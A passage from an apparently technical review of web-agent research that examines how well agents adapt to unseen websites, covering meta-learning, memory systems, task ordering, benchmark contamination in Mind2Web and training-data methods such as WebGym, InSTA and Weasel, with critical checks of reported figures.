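For CogAgent, Verma and colleagues used meta-learning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model to do well on its training tasks straight away. Meta-learning looks for a starting point from which a little practice on a new website will help a lot. Each round of training has three steps:

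1. Make a temporary copy of the model and train it on two practice tasks from one website.
2. Test the copy on two other tasks and work out which change to its weights would reduce its errors.
3. Discard the copy and apply that change to the original model.

Let θ be the model's weights, *A*ᵢ its error on the practice tasks for website *i*, and *B*ᵢ its error on the other two tasks. The copy's weights are

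θᵢ = θ − α ∇*A*ᵢ(θ)

and the update to the original model is

θ ← θ − β Σᵢ ∇*B*ᵢ(θᵢ)

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The values α and β set the size of each change. The second formula uses the gradient at the copy's weights to change the original's weights, so the original improves based on how well it performs after practice rather than before.

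This is a first-order approximation. The exact method would also account for how changing the original weights alters the copy, by multiplying each gradient by *I* − α∇²*A*ᵢ(θ), where *I* is the identity matrix and ∇² stands for the second derivatives. That takes a great deal of computation for a model with 18 billion weights. Verma and colleagues set the second derivatives to zero, citing earlier work in which this made little difference to performance.

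CogAgent was first trained on four tasks from each of the 73 training websites, 292 in total. During this training, a copy of the model practised on some tasks and was then tested on two others, one from the same website and one from a different website in the same domain. The trained model then practised on two tasks from each new website, or from each new domain, before attempting the rest. The results are averages over five runs with different practice tasks.

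### How much did adaptation help?

The table shows task success before and after adaptation. "With labels" means SeeAct marked the elements on the screenshots. VisualWebArena checks whether a task succeeded and doesn't require the agent to follow a recording.

| Agent | Cross-website | Cross-domain | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.83% → 22.46% | 19.49% → 23.97% | 17.56% → 21.36% |
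| GPT-4o with labels | 15.89% → 23.10% | 19.88% → 24.06% | 18.04% → 23.15% |
| CogAgent | 12.42% → 16.96% | 15.20% → 19.66% | 6.43% → 8.47% |

CogAgent's "before" scores come from ordinary fine-tuning on all 1,009 training tasks, more than three times as many as the meta-learned version used.

Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from the text of the demonstration. With labels, a text-only demonstration raised cross-website task success to 22.15%, and including its screenshots added 0.95 points, or about one task. Screenshots helped in every comparison that Verma and colleagues report, by up to 3.78 points, so the effect is probably real but small.

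The researchers also tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations on a sample of 30 tasks and found only slight gains after the first. But the standard error of a 23% success rate on 30 tasks is about 8 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement.

For CogAgent, they compared three sources for the two tasks that test the temporary copy. These are the task success rates after adaptation:

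| Source of the two tasks | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Same site as the practice tasks | 17.28% | 18.20% |
| Another site in the same domain | 16.50% | 20.22% |
| One from each | 16.96% | 19.66% |

Same-site pairs did best on the cross-website set, where CogAgent's practice and test sites are the same, and other-site pairs did best on the cross-domain set, where they usually differ. This makes sense, but the difference on the cross-website set is about one task.

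The cross-domain result for same-site pairs also appears to contain an error. Its element accuracy (61.36%), operation F1 (62.79) and step success (55.71%) are identical to those of the ordinarily fine-tuned CogAgent. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on three measures, so someone probably copied the figures from the wrong row. The task success rate differs, but is safer treated as uncertain too.

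### Was it the meta-learning or the extra data?

The CogAgent model with ordinary fine-tuning was not trained on the two tasks from the new website. Its lower score could mean that meta-learning works better, or only that training on two tasks from the new site helps. Researchers would have to train it on the same two tasks to separate these explanations.

A second baseline gives some indication. Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned CogAgent in the ordinary way on the same 292 tasks that they used for meta-learning. The meta-learned model's lead over it in step success was:

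- 3.1 points on the cross-task set, where neither model practised further
- 5.1 points on the cross-domain set, after two practice tasks from each domain
- 11.1 points on the cross-website set, after two practice tasks from each site

Meta-learning seems to help a little without any adaptation, and much of the remaining gain seems to come from practice on the test site. The three test sets differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough.

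### A demonstrated website is no longer unseen

A demonstration from the test site makes the site familiar to the agent, but it can also overlap with the test tasks, just as Mind2Web's training set overlaps with its cross-task set. If the demonstration shows how to find a one-way flight and a test task is to find another, the agent can mostly copy the steps.

Verma and colleagues used word overlap to redraw the cross-task set, but they report no similar check between demonstrations and test tasks. Averaging over several random selections makes the result depend less on one lucky demonstration, but any of the selected demonstrations may still closely resemble a test task.

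Test tasks that nearly repeat a demonstration probably explain little of the gain on VisualWebArena. Its 910 tasks come from 233 templates, so a typical task has about three others that differ only in their details. One demonstration on each of three websites would therefore closely match about nine test tasks, or 1% of the total, but GPT-4o with labels gained 5.1 points. The same calculation isn't possible for Mind2Web because it has no templates.

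Another possibility is that any demonstration would have helped, whichever website it came from. An example shows the model how to format its answers and, on Mind2Web, which habits score well. The cross-domain results suggest that this matters. GPT-4o's step success rose by 3.5 points on that set, although nearly all the test tasks were on different sites from the demonstrations. It rose by 3.9 points on the cross-website set, where the demonstration always came from the same site as the task.

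Verma and colleagues didn't test demonstrations from unrelated websites, but a later experiment included a similar control. Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience*, gave an agent notes from earlier tasks and tested it on WebVoyager, a collection of tasks on popular websites. The agent completed 36.3% of tasks without notes and 51.8% with notes chosen for each task. When the researchers instead gave it notes meant for a different website, it completed 40.6%, so about a quarter of the improvement didn't depend on having the right notes.

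### Do the gains add up?

The cross-website set has 142 tasks, so GPT-4o's 7.2-point gain is about 10 tasks. Whether chance could explain the gain depends on how many tasks the agent newly solved and how many it newly failed. If it newly solved 10 and newly failed none, a sign test gives a 0.2% probability of a split at least that uneven by chance alone. If it newly solved 20 and newly failed 10, the probability is about 10%. Verma and colleagues report only the totals, not these counts. The tasks also come from just 10 websites, which makes the result less certain than either probability suggests.

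It is also unclear whether the unadapted agents were scored on the same remaining tasks. Removing one task per site leaves 132 of the 142. If the removed tasks were chosen at random, this should make little difference on average. The unadapted GPT-4o's score would rise from 15.9% to about 17.1% at most, if it had failed all 10 removed tasks.

A larger problem is that the reported overall gain of 7.2 points is higher than the gain for any task length. On the cross-website set, GPT-4o with labels improved from 57.5% to 62.6% on tasks of up to three actions, from 14.1% to 19.2% on tasks of four to nine, and from 0.6% to 2.5% on longer ones, so no group gained more than 5.1 points. The overall gain can't be higher than all three if both overall scores cover the same tasks, because it would then be their weighted average.

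The overall score before adaptation limits how many tasks can be in each group, and therefore limits the score after adaptation. The table compares these calculated limits with the reported scores. For CogAgent, the "before" score comes from ordinary fine-tuning on 292 tasks, the version for which Verma and colleagues give this breakdown.

| Agent and test set | Before | After, as reported | After, calculated from the groups |
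|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cross-website | 15.9% | 23.1% | 18.7–21.0% |
| GPT-4o, cross-domain | 19.9% | 24.1% | 23.5–25.1% |
| CogAgent, cross-website | 10.1% | 17.0% | 12.1–12.3% |
| CogAgent, cross-domain | 13.3% | 19.7% | 16.8% |

Only GPT-4o's cross-domain result is consistent between the overall scores and the breakdowns. Leaving the demonstration tasks out of the later scores can't explain the other differences, even if the agents would have failed all of those tasks. Either the overall scores or the breakdowns must contain errors, and the published figures don't show which. Adaptation improved performance in both sets of figures, but the gain on the cross-website set may be 3 to 5 points for GPT-4o and about 2 for CogAgent, rather than 7 for each.

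### Reusing recordings from other websites

Some methods need no new demonstrations. In *Synapse*, Zheng and colleagues put complete recordings of similar training tasks in the prompt. The recordings come from other sites, so the test website stays unseen.

Whole recordings take up a lot of space, so Synapse keeps only five elements from the current page and three from each earlier page. With GPT-3.5, the shorter pages raised average step success by 32% over Deng and colleagues' prompting method. Showing complete recordings brought the improvement to 50%, and choosing similar ones to 56%. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the prompt presented the task.

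Tan, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree*, explain that a recording from another site can mislead an agent because, although the goal may still apply, the element identifiers and sequence of pages may not exist on the new site. Their system divides each recording into stages, such as filtering search results, and stores what the page should look like before and after each stage. It also replaces element identifiers with descriptions such as "the search button". The agent first works out which stage it has reached, then looks for an element that fits the description. Tan and colleagues report that this works better than storing plain recordings, especially on new websites and in new domains.

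### Learning from the test tasks

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) turns an agent's experience into short routines called workflows. A workflow might describe how to search for a product on a shopping site, with a placeholder for the product's name. The offline version extracts workflows from the training set before testing starts. The online version starts with no workflows and learns them from the test tasks. After each attempt that a language model judges successful, the system extracts workflows for later tasks on the same website.

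The table shows step success for GPT-4. The scores without workflows are those of Deng and colleagues.

| Version | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workflows | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| Offline | 45.1% | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| Online | 43.6% | 33.9% | 35.5% |

Wang and colleagues list a lower cross-domain baseline of 18.6%, but that is Deng and colleagues' score for GPT-3.5. The online version appears to gain 16.9 points over this baseline in new domains, but it gains 9.1 over GPT-4's actual score. Even the 9.1-point gain is rough, because GPT-4 was tested on samples of 50 tasks. The correction also weakens the paper's claim that the advantage over the baseline grows as the test tasks become less like the training tasks, since the gain on the cross-website set is only 3.8 points.

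Better individual steps didn't lead to more completed tasks on unfamiliar sites. Online workflows raised task success from 2.0% to 4.0% on the cross-task set, but task success with them was 1.6% on the cross-website set and 1.7% on the cross-domain set, both slightly below GPT-4's 2.0% without workflows.

On Mind2Web, an agent that learns from test tasks by storing the pages it sees is also storing part of a human demonstration, because the dataset restores the correct history after every mistake. On a live site, the agent would have to find those pages itself.

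*WebChallenger* (2026) explores each website in advance, without a demonstration or a user's task. It divides pages into sections, stores a short summary of each, and lets the agent open only the sections it needs. Here too, the site is no longer unseen when testing begins.

### Newer memory systems

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, compared several kinds of memory on all three Mind2Web sets. Their own system has a language model score each attempt for signs of success and for whether its lessons are likely to apply elsewhere. The score stays attached to each memory and affects whether the system later uses it, merges it with another or retires it. Lessons from failures become warnings. Another system in the comparison, ReasoningBank, stores general lessons from successes and failures but manages them less closely. These are the step success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

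| Memory | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 43.4% | 42.8% |
| Synapse | 53.7% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.2% | 44.8% | 43.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.0% | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| MemGuard | 60.6% | 53.0% | 53.0% |

Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory added at most 1.4 points, much less than they did with older models. MemGuard added 7.5 to 10.2 points and raised cross-website task success from 5.0% to 7.5%.

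These results may not be comparable with other Mind2Web scores. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents averaged 10 to 15 steps per task, depending on the memory system. Under the usual scoring, the recording fixes the number of steps, which averages about seven. The agents also kept their memory between tasks throughout the benchmark. If the cross-domain tasks came last, as they do in the usual listing, the agents had hundreds of earlier tasks to learn from.

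Sui and colleagues' system, AutoMMemo, uses an AI model to write and revise a program that selects what to store from past tasks and what to retrieve. The system learned from 108 Mind2Web training tasks on five websites, and its memory then stayed fixed. On 393 separate test tasks, it raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate from 22.3% to 45.3%. A language model judged success, so these figures aren't comparable with scores that require every step to match a recording.

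Sui and colleagues report only the combined score, but most of the improvement must have come from unseen websites. The gain equals about 90 tasks, and only 26 of the test tasks were on the five familiar sites. Even if all 26 had changed from failure to success, the other 367 tasks would still show a gain of about 17 points.

Simpler memories often made the same model worse. Retrieving past recordings lowered its success rate to 15.4%, and ReasoningBank lowered it to 19.2%. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation, since 93% of the test tasks were on websites that the stored recordings didn't cover. A stronger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, gained 1.7 points from retrieved recordings, possibly because it was better at ignoring details that didn't apply.

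### Why the order of tasks matters

The online version of Agent Workflow Memory learns during the test and handles each website separately, so only the first task on each site is completely new to it. The original cross-website set has 177 tasks on 10 sites, so the agent attempts 167 of them after at least one other task on the same site. The agent's overall score therefore combines its performance on unfamiliar websites with its performance on sites where it may already have done 16 tasks.

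Early mistakes can also affect later tasks. If the agent wrongly judges its first attempt a success, it may store a bad routine and follow it again. An early success can instead help with later tasks. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) notes that an estimate based on 7 successes and 3 failures is the same whatever order they came in, but an agent that changes its behaviour after the first few results may no longer get 7 successes. The effect isn't always large, since reordering 80 non-web tasks changed that system's accuracy only from 85.0% to 83.8%.

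In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on web tasks. They reran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini and noticed that WebArena's usual order tends to put easier tasks first. In that order, ReasoningBank improved average success by 1.5 points, which could have been chance. When they shuffled the tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than the same agent without memory.

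Some stored lessons were plausible but useless, such as advice to use a programming interface when the agent could only use a browser. Ye and colleagues gave the system clearer information about its environment and the tasks, which recovered 31% of the loss. Memory also made results less repeatable. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

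The order of tasks can change which method looks best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) presented the same five learning tasks in three orders, and a different method performed best each time. The *MemGuard* comparison gave every method the tasks in the same order, which is fair for that order but doesn't show whether the ranking would hold in another.

*AgentStream* (2026) measures learning as an agent's score with memory minus the same model's score without it, so a negative result means that experience lowered the score. Researchers could calculate this difference on Mind2Web for each task after the first on a website, averaging over several random task orders. That would show how many tasks an agent needs on a new site before its experience starts to help.

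## When can a website count as unseen?

Once an agent has practised on a website, its score there no longer measures how it handles an unfamiliar one. But a model may also have met the site, or even the test task, long before anyone used it in a test. Suppose the task is to find a refundable fare on united.com. The model could have had four kinds of exposure:

- Its pretraining text, the huge collection from which a language model first learns, may include United's pages. The model may then know the site's menu names, web addresses and fare types without having practised a single click.
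- Its agent training data may include other tasks on United's site, so it has practised with the search form and the date picker.
- Its training data may include the test task itself, perhaps slightly reworded.
- Its training data may include the recorded answer, meaning the actions that the test counts as right.

Memorising the recorded answer is especially useful on Mind2Web, because the scoring accepts only the demonstrator's route. It helps less on live websites, which keep changing. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated recording.

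### What Mind2Web's test sets rule out

The table shows what each test set rules out for a model whose only agent training was on Mind2Web's own training set.

| Exposure | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's pages in pretraining text | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Site in agent training data | Present by design | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Test task | Ruled out, except for near-repeats | Ruled out | Ruled out |
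| Recorded answer | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Even this holds only if the model's earlier training contained nothing from Mind2Web. That is safe to assume for Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the original experiments, because the tasks had not yet been published. For a model trained since then, the split determines only which Mind2Web websites it sees during fine-tuning. If the developers also trained it on other websites, as Mano-7B's did, those may include some of the "unseen" ones.

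No Mind2Web test set guarantees that a model wasn't exposed to its websites during pretraining. The sites are popular in the United States, so the web text used to train a language model probably includes pages from most of them. Nobody knows how much this raises scores. Excluding all such sites from the definition of "unseen" would leave very little of the popular web to test on. In practice, researchers usually call a website unseen if it is absent from the agent training data they added themselves.

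### Test data that anyone can download

The OSU NLP Group leaves the test sets out of Mind2Web's main download "to prevent potential data leakage" and directs researchers to its code repository for them. The multimodal version is easier to get, because Inspect Evals downloads it automatically. Voxel51, a company that makes software for exploring image datasets, also hosts copies of the cross-website set (*mind2web multimodal test website*) and the cross-domain set (*mind2web multimodal test domain*), and a short command loads either one.

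The multimodal data includes the correct answers, so a company collecting examples of people using websites could accidentally train on those answers, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

The Inspect Evals documentation is inconsistent about which set is the default, but it justifies using the training set by saying that scores then reflect the model's choice of action more than the quality of the candidate filter. For a model that has never trained on Mind2Web, the training tasks are as new as the test tasks. But the training set is the part developers are most likely to have used, so anyone who wants to measure generalisation should explicitly select a test set.

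### Benchmarks with a common ancestor

Keeping a benchmark out of training is not enough if the training data includes another benchmark with much the same material. According to Xue and colleagues, a language model generated WebVoyager's tasks using modified Mind2Web tasks as examples. Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on live websites. Of these, 191 come from Mind2Web, including 24 that were rewritten, and 75 are new. The other 34 come from Mind2Web-Live, which is itself adapted from Mind2Web.

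Xue and colleagues don't report how many of the 225 inherited tasks come from Mind2Web's training set. That set contains 43% of all Mind2Web tasks, so about 97 would come from it if they chose tasks without regard to the split. A model fine-tuned on Mind2Web in the standard way would then have trained on the original versions of almost a third of Online-Mind2Web's tasks, although some of the recordings would be out of date.

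*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* gives a hint of how overlap between training and test data can affect scores. Training Llama-3.2-3B on ADP, a collection of agent datasets that includes Mind2Web, raised its success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 11.4% to 24.1%, which the paper attributes to overlap between ADP and the benchmark. The same training raised its success rate on WebArena-Lite, whose locally hosted sites are further from the ADP data, from 3.0% to 9.1%. The gain in percentage points was about twice as large on Online-Mind2Web, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Overlap doesn't guarantee a gain, since Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on both tests after training on the same data, possibly because ADP's mixed formats disrupted the way it writes its actions.

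### Deleting every training task on the test sites

*WebGym*, published in January 2026, pools tasks from 10 existing collections, including Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live. *WebGym* argues that holding out one or two whole collections is an unreliable way to test an agent trained on the rest, because benchmarks share websites, subject areas and types of task.

The researchers separated the data by website instead. When a task didn't name a site, they had GPT-4o infer one. They then set aside 1,167 test tasks, each from a different website, and deleted every training task on those sites.

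Using one task per site also avoids the clustered failures that make Mind2Web's cross-website scores imprecise. On WebGym's test set, a success rate of 42.9% has a standard error of only about 1.4 percentage points.

That was the final score of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 26.2% before training. It attempted training tasks on live websites while keeping written notes from step to step. GPT-4o judged each attempt against a checklist of the task's requirements. Training then made the actions from successful attempts more likely and ignored the failures. The researchers also left out any action that hadn't changed the screen, because the model tended to repeat useless clicks. They compared the result with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both now old models. GPT-4o scored 27.1% on the test without this training, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 tasks.

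The researchers tested how the choice of training tasks affected the result. The table shows the best score reached under each setting.

| Training tasks | Success on unseen sites | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the subdomains removed, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0% | – |
| Breadth: all subdomains, same mix of difficulty | 34.5% | +3.5 points |
| Size: easy tasks only, from a much larger pool | 36.9% | +2.4 points |
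| Depth: all difficulty levels in their natural proportions | 38.2% | +1.3 points |
| Same tasks, with fewer steps allowed per attempt | 42.9% | +4.7 points |

The breadth result is the most relevant to unfamiliar websites. Removing half of the subdomains (finer subject areas) left about 150,000 tasks. The model made only about 36,000 attempts, so it had less variety but did not run short of fresh tasks. The 3.5-point difference is an average over the whole test set, which includes tasks from both the kept and the removed subdomains. If half of the test tasks were in removed subdomains and scores fell only on those, the loss on them would be about 7 points.

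The size test is harder to interpret because it also changed the difficulty of the tasks. The original mix took 80% of its practice from medium and hard tasks, although about 80% of the available tasks are easy. The model therefore repeated the same harder tasks, and its test scores began to fall after roughly 36,000 attempts. Switching to easy tasks gave it many more distinct tasks and websites. The gain from depth came mainly on medium tasks and is small enough that it could be due to chance.

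Together, the three changes to the task set account for 7.2 of the 16.7 points gained. The shorter step limit, which is unrelated to which websites the model practised on, accounts for 4.7. The model had already gained the other 4.8 with the narrowest set of tasks. These figures are peaks on the test set itself, so they are probably slightly too high.

"Unseen" here means only that a website was absent from WebGym's training tasks. Qwen's developers had already trained the model on data from web environments, which may have included some of the test sites. The 16.7-point gain is better evidence of generalisation than the 42.9% score, because the model had the same earlier exposure before and after WebGym training. Even so, that training could have helped the model make better use of anything it already knew about the test sites.

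Deleting tasks based on the website named in them can also miss sites that an agent visits along the way. One WebGym task starts on a site for research papers and requires the agent to find a university's website. A training task like this could take the agent to a test site that isn't named in the task.

### Looser rules in three other projects

Other projects from 2026 give weaker guarantees that a website is unseen. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on a selection of WebGym's tasks. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) built a large open collection of recordings. The recreated-websites paper used a system called VeriEnv to train agents on copies of real sites.

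| Project | Removed from training | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| *WebGym* | Every task on the 1,167 test sites | How many tasks this deleted |
| *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* | Sites that overlap with its tests | Which sites, and how many |
| Yang and colleagues | Tasks that overlap with their tests | How they identified overlap, and how many test sites remained |
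| Gupta and colleagues | No test sites, as far as the paper states | How much of the data is on test sites |

WebGym contains tasks from Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, two of the three benchmarks Yang and colleagues tested on, so they removed the overlapping tasks from its data. They mention no such rule for websites. They also dropped tasks on obscure or unstable sites, which probably made overlap in websites more likely, since benchmarks favour popular sites too. Their initial 412 demonstrations came from a part of WebGym built around WebVoyager, their third benchmark.

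Training removed 45% of the agent's failures on WebVoyager, 46% on DeepShop and 51% on Online-Mind2Web. If familiar websites were the main reason for the improvement, the reduction should have been largest on WebVoyager. These results are only weak evidence against an effect of familiarity, because the agent may have practised on sites from all three benchmarks.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately included test websites in their training tasks. They wrote some of their task templates mainly for WebVoyager's sites. They also gave a language model all the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web tasks for a given site and asked for similar ones that were "not simply paraphrases". For some Online-Mind2Web tasks, they substituted another site of the same kind. They aimed to match the kinds of task in the benchmarks. The agent was therefore trained on test sites, and possibly on close variants of test tasks,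 so its scores on those two benchmarks don't measure performance on unseen websites.

The imitation may not have helped much, though. MolmoWeb-8B led Fara-7B, a Microsoft agent of similar size, by 16.1 points on DeepShop, which supplied no examples, but by only 4.7 points on WebVoyager and 1.2 on Online-Mind2Web. Fara-7B's training data isn't public, so it may have had overlaps too. Gupta and colleagues committed to releasing their data, which would let other researchers count how many recordings come from test sites.

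The rule in the recreated-websites paper is stricter, but its numbers are hard to reconcile. The paper takes the sites it copies from Mind2Web and excludes any that overlap with WebArena-Lite or Online-Mind2Web. Online-Mind2Web covers 136 websites, and its 75 new tasks can account for at most 75 of them, so at least 61 should also be in Mind2Web. Removing those from Mind2Web's 137 sites would leave no more than 76 to copy, but the agents trained on 97.

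The researchers skipped 80 Online-Mind2Web tasks on sites that block agents, and a possible innocent explanation is that they didn't count those as test sites. But the paper explains the entire drop from 136 candidate sites to 97 by copies that failed to work, and it doesn't show where the exclusion took place. A list of the training sites would settle this.

The results on WebArena-Lite are safer evidence of generalisation to unseen websites, because its sites are not on Mind2Web's list. VeriEnv raised Qwen3-4B's success rate there from 7.9% to 13.9%, a gain of 10 tasks out of 165, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 3.0% to 12.7%.

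### What each remedy costs

Deleting test sites from the training data allows agents to be tested on real websites, but they lose practice on those sites, which are often the popular ones that users care about most. Deletion also can't remove anything from the base model's earlier training, and a deleted site's design may still be familiar. Many online shops run on the same software, such as Shopify, so an agent can practise the same checkout page under another shop's name.

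A copy of a website is safe to practise on and easy to reset. VeriEnv gives screenshots of the real site to a coding agent, which builds working pages and a database in an average of 83.5 minutes, for $3.60. Four graduate students who examined a sample of the copies rated their appearance 4.7 out of 5, but search worked properly in only 81% of cases. The automatic check of whether an agent had succeeded was right for 76% of the tasks. The copies can also contain nonsense, such as a trending release called "Open-architected maximized Local Area Network" on the copy of Discogs, a music database.

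A copy of a familiar website still counts as seen, even if its code is new. The same researchers prepared agents for WebArena's sites by training them only on copies, and the agents' success rose over successive rounds of training. A developer who trains on a copy of united.com should therefore count United's site as seen.

Invented websites, such as the 65 that Pham-Dinh and colleagues built, can rule out all four kinds of exposure until the sites or their tasks get into someone's training data. But they are likely to be tidier than real sites, with fewer adverts, pop-ups and leftovers from old redesigns, and they may all reflect their builders' habits.

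Private websites, such as a company's internal purchasing system, are real sites that the programs collecting pretraining text mostly can't reach. They would be the most realistic test for a business that wants to use an agent on its own software, but other researchers can't repeat the test. Using a closed model also means sending the private pages to its developer, so the site stays unseen only if the developer doesn't train on them. A private system may also be a customised version of a commercial product with public manuals, so the model may already know a good deal about it.

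A website launched after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. Testing on such sites is an easy way to use the real web, but it works only for models with a known training date, and researchers need new sites for each generation of models. New sites are also unrepresentative. Most are small and many use standard templates, so an agent's results on them are weak evidence of how it would do on an old airline site with 20 years of accumulated menus. A redesign of an established site is a narrower test, because the layout changes but the company's products and terms stay the same.

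### What outsiders can't check

Gupta and colleagues point out that the most capable web agents rely on proprietary models whose training data is undisclosed. Outsiders can't check which websites such a model was trained on, whether its developer removed any test sites, or whether the data included Mind2Web's test recordings. Being able to download a model, as with Fara-7B, doesn't solve this.

One indirect test is to ask a model to reproduce a recorded sequence of clicks without seeing the pages. If it can, it has probably trained on the recording. Failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can benefit from training data that it can't recite.

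Researchers could also compare a model's scores on Online-Mind2Web's 75 new tasks and its 225 inherited ones. They would need to allow for differences in difficulty, for example by running a model that predates Mind2Web on the same tasks. An unusually large advantage on the inherited tasks would suggest that the newer model had trained on Mind2Web or something derived from it. The comparison would work best for models trained before Online-Mind2Web came out in 2025, since later ones may have trained on the new tasks as well. It wouldn't detect training on other tasks from the same websites if that raised both scores equally.

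## What kind of training helps agents on websites they have not seen?

Researchers have tried four ways of training agents for unfamiliar websites: collecting recordings from many more sites, picking better steps from existing recordings, having the agent practise single interactions such as dragging a slider, and exploring a few sites thoroughly. They worked mostly with small open models and reported gains on unseen sites with every approach. The cause of the gains is less clear, because a new set of recordings usually changes several things at once.

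### More websites

Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, describe a pipeline called InSTA that collects recordings without human annotators. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, did all the work in three stages:

1. It read the addresses of the million most prominent sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It rejected about 85% of them as unsafe or unsuitable and wrote one short task for each of the others, 146,746 in total.
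2. As an agent, it attempted each task on the live site, taking at most 10 actions.
3. As a judge, it estimated the probability that each attempt had succeeded.

The judge rated success as certain for 16.7% of the tasks. Trabucco and colleagues then dropped attempts that had fewer than three actions or ran into errors or blocks, which left 7,463 recordings, about 5% of the tasks. Some of these recordings are probably failures, because when people checked the judge on a smaller set of sites, 13% of the attempts it had labelled successes with high confidence had failed.

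The test set is 500 recordings chosen at random, and the other 6,963 are the training set. Each site has only one task, so no test site appears in training. However, the pipeline counts addresses such as support.apple.com and podcasts.apple.com as different sites, so the training data may include sites closely related to a few of the test sites.

InSTA trained Flan-T5-Large on Mind2Web's human recordings and Llama 3.1 8B on those of WebLINX, the dataset of browsing by dialogue. It also trained a second version of each model on a mix of 80% human recordings and 20% InSTA data. The two versions did about equally well on each benchmark's own test. On the 500 varied sites, adding InSTA data raised step accuracy by 156.3% for the Mind2Web model and 149.0% for the WebLINX model.

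These are relative gains, and Trabucco and colleagues show the underlying scores only in a chart. A rise of 156.3% multiplies a score by 2.563, and no score can exceed 100%, so the model trained only on Mind2Web got at most 39% of steps right. Its result could be a rise from 10% to 26% or from 35% to 90%. The same calculation gives a limit of 40% for the WebLINX model.

The 500 test recordings also come from the same pipeline as the added training data. They show the steps that Llama 3.1 70B took, so a model trained on thousands of Llama's other attempts has learned to imitate Llama's choices as well as to use unfamiliar sites. InSTA's agent could also go straight to a web address, go back a page or mark the task as finished, and Mind2Web has none of these operations. If the test included such steps, a model trained only on Mind2Web almost certainly got them wrong.

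Mind2Web's cross-website test avoids this problem because its 10 websites were not seen in training. Trabucco and colleagues found that adding InSTA data, which covers thousands of other websites, improved results on this test mainly when human data was scarce. It raised step accuracy by 89.5% when the model had only 32 recorded human actions, equivalent to about four tasks. The gain fell to 12.1% with 256 actions and to roughly zero with the full training set.

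Differences between the tasks may explain this. InSTA's tasks never require logging in or changing anything on a site, and the agent succeeded most often at simple lookups, such as finding contact information or opening hours. Because only successful attempts are kept, these lookups make up an even larger share of the training data. Many Mind2Web tasks require filling in a long form, which an agent may not learn to do well from InSTA's recordings.

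Trabucco and colleagues later repeated the experiment with newer models and scored agents on completing whole tasks instead of matching individual steps. According to *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 10,500 successful attempts, collected mainly with the much larger Qwen3-235B. The smaller model's success rate on 3,000 generated tasks from 3,000 sites rose from 11.5% to about 56%. Qwen3-235B judged both the training data and this test, but the improvement was also large when three other models judged the test.

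The small model also did well on WebVoyager, whose tasks come from outside the pipeline. According to two of the four judges, it completed more of them than two of three much larger untuned models. This is better evidence of transfer than the step scores, but it doesn't show that the number of websites was responsible, because no model in the comparison was trained on as many recordings from only a few sites.

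### Better steps from the same recordings

InSTA filters out whole recordings. Weasel, the method developed by Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, filters out single steps. From each recording it tries to pick a set *J* of fixed size that maximises

Σ Φ(*j*) + λ Σ *D*(*i*, *j*)

The first sum covers every step in the set, and the second covers every pair of steps. The importance Φ(*j*) measures how similar the text of the page at step *j* is to the user's goal. The diversity *D*(*i*, *j*) measures how much steps *i* and *j* differ in their pages or in the agent's reasoning and action, whichever difference is larger. The weight λ is 1.

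Suppose a recording has three steps with importance 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and Weasel can keep only two. Steps 1 and 2 are nearly identical, with a diversity of 0.1, so they score 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.6. Steps 1 and 3 have a diversity of 0.6, so they score 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.9. Weasel would keep steps 1 and 3, even though step 2 is closer to the goal than step 3.

Checking every possible set of steps would take too long for long recordings, so Weasel starts with the best pair and repeatedly adds the step that raises the total score most. Diversity matters more as the set grows because it is scored for each pair of steps, and five steps have five importance scores but ten diversity scores. Weasel compares steps only within the same recording, so it removes repetition within a recording but can't favour recordings from unusual websites.

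Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues also cut each training page down to the elements around the correct one. They trained three models on AgentTrek and tested them on other collections without further training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. Both 10,000-step versions use shortened pages, while the 52,000-step version uses full pages.

| Model and test | No training | All 52,000 steps | 10,000 random steps | 10,000 steps chosen by Weasel |
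|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebArena-Lite | 5.5 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
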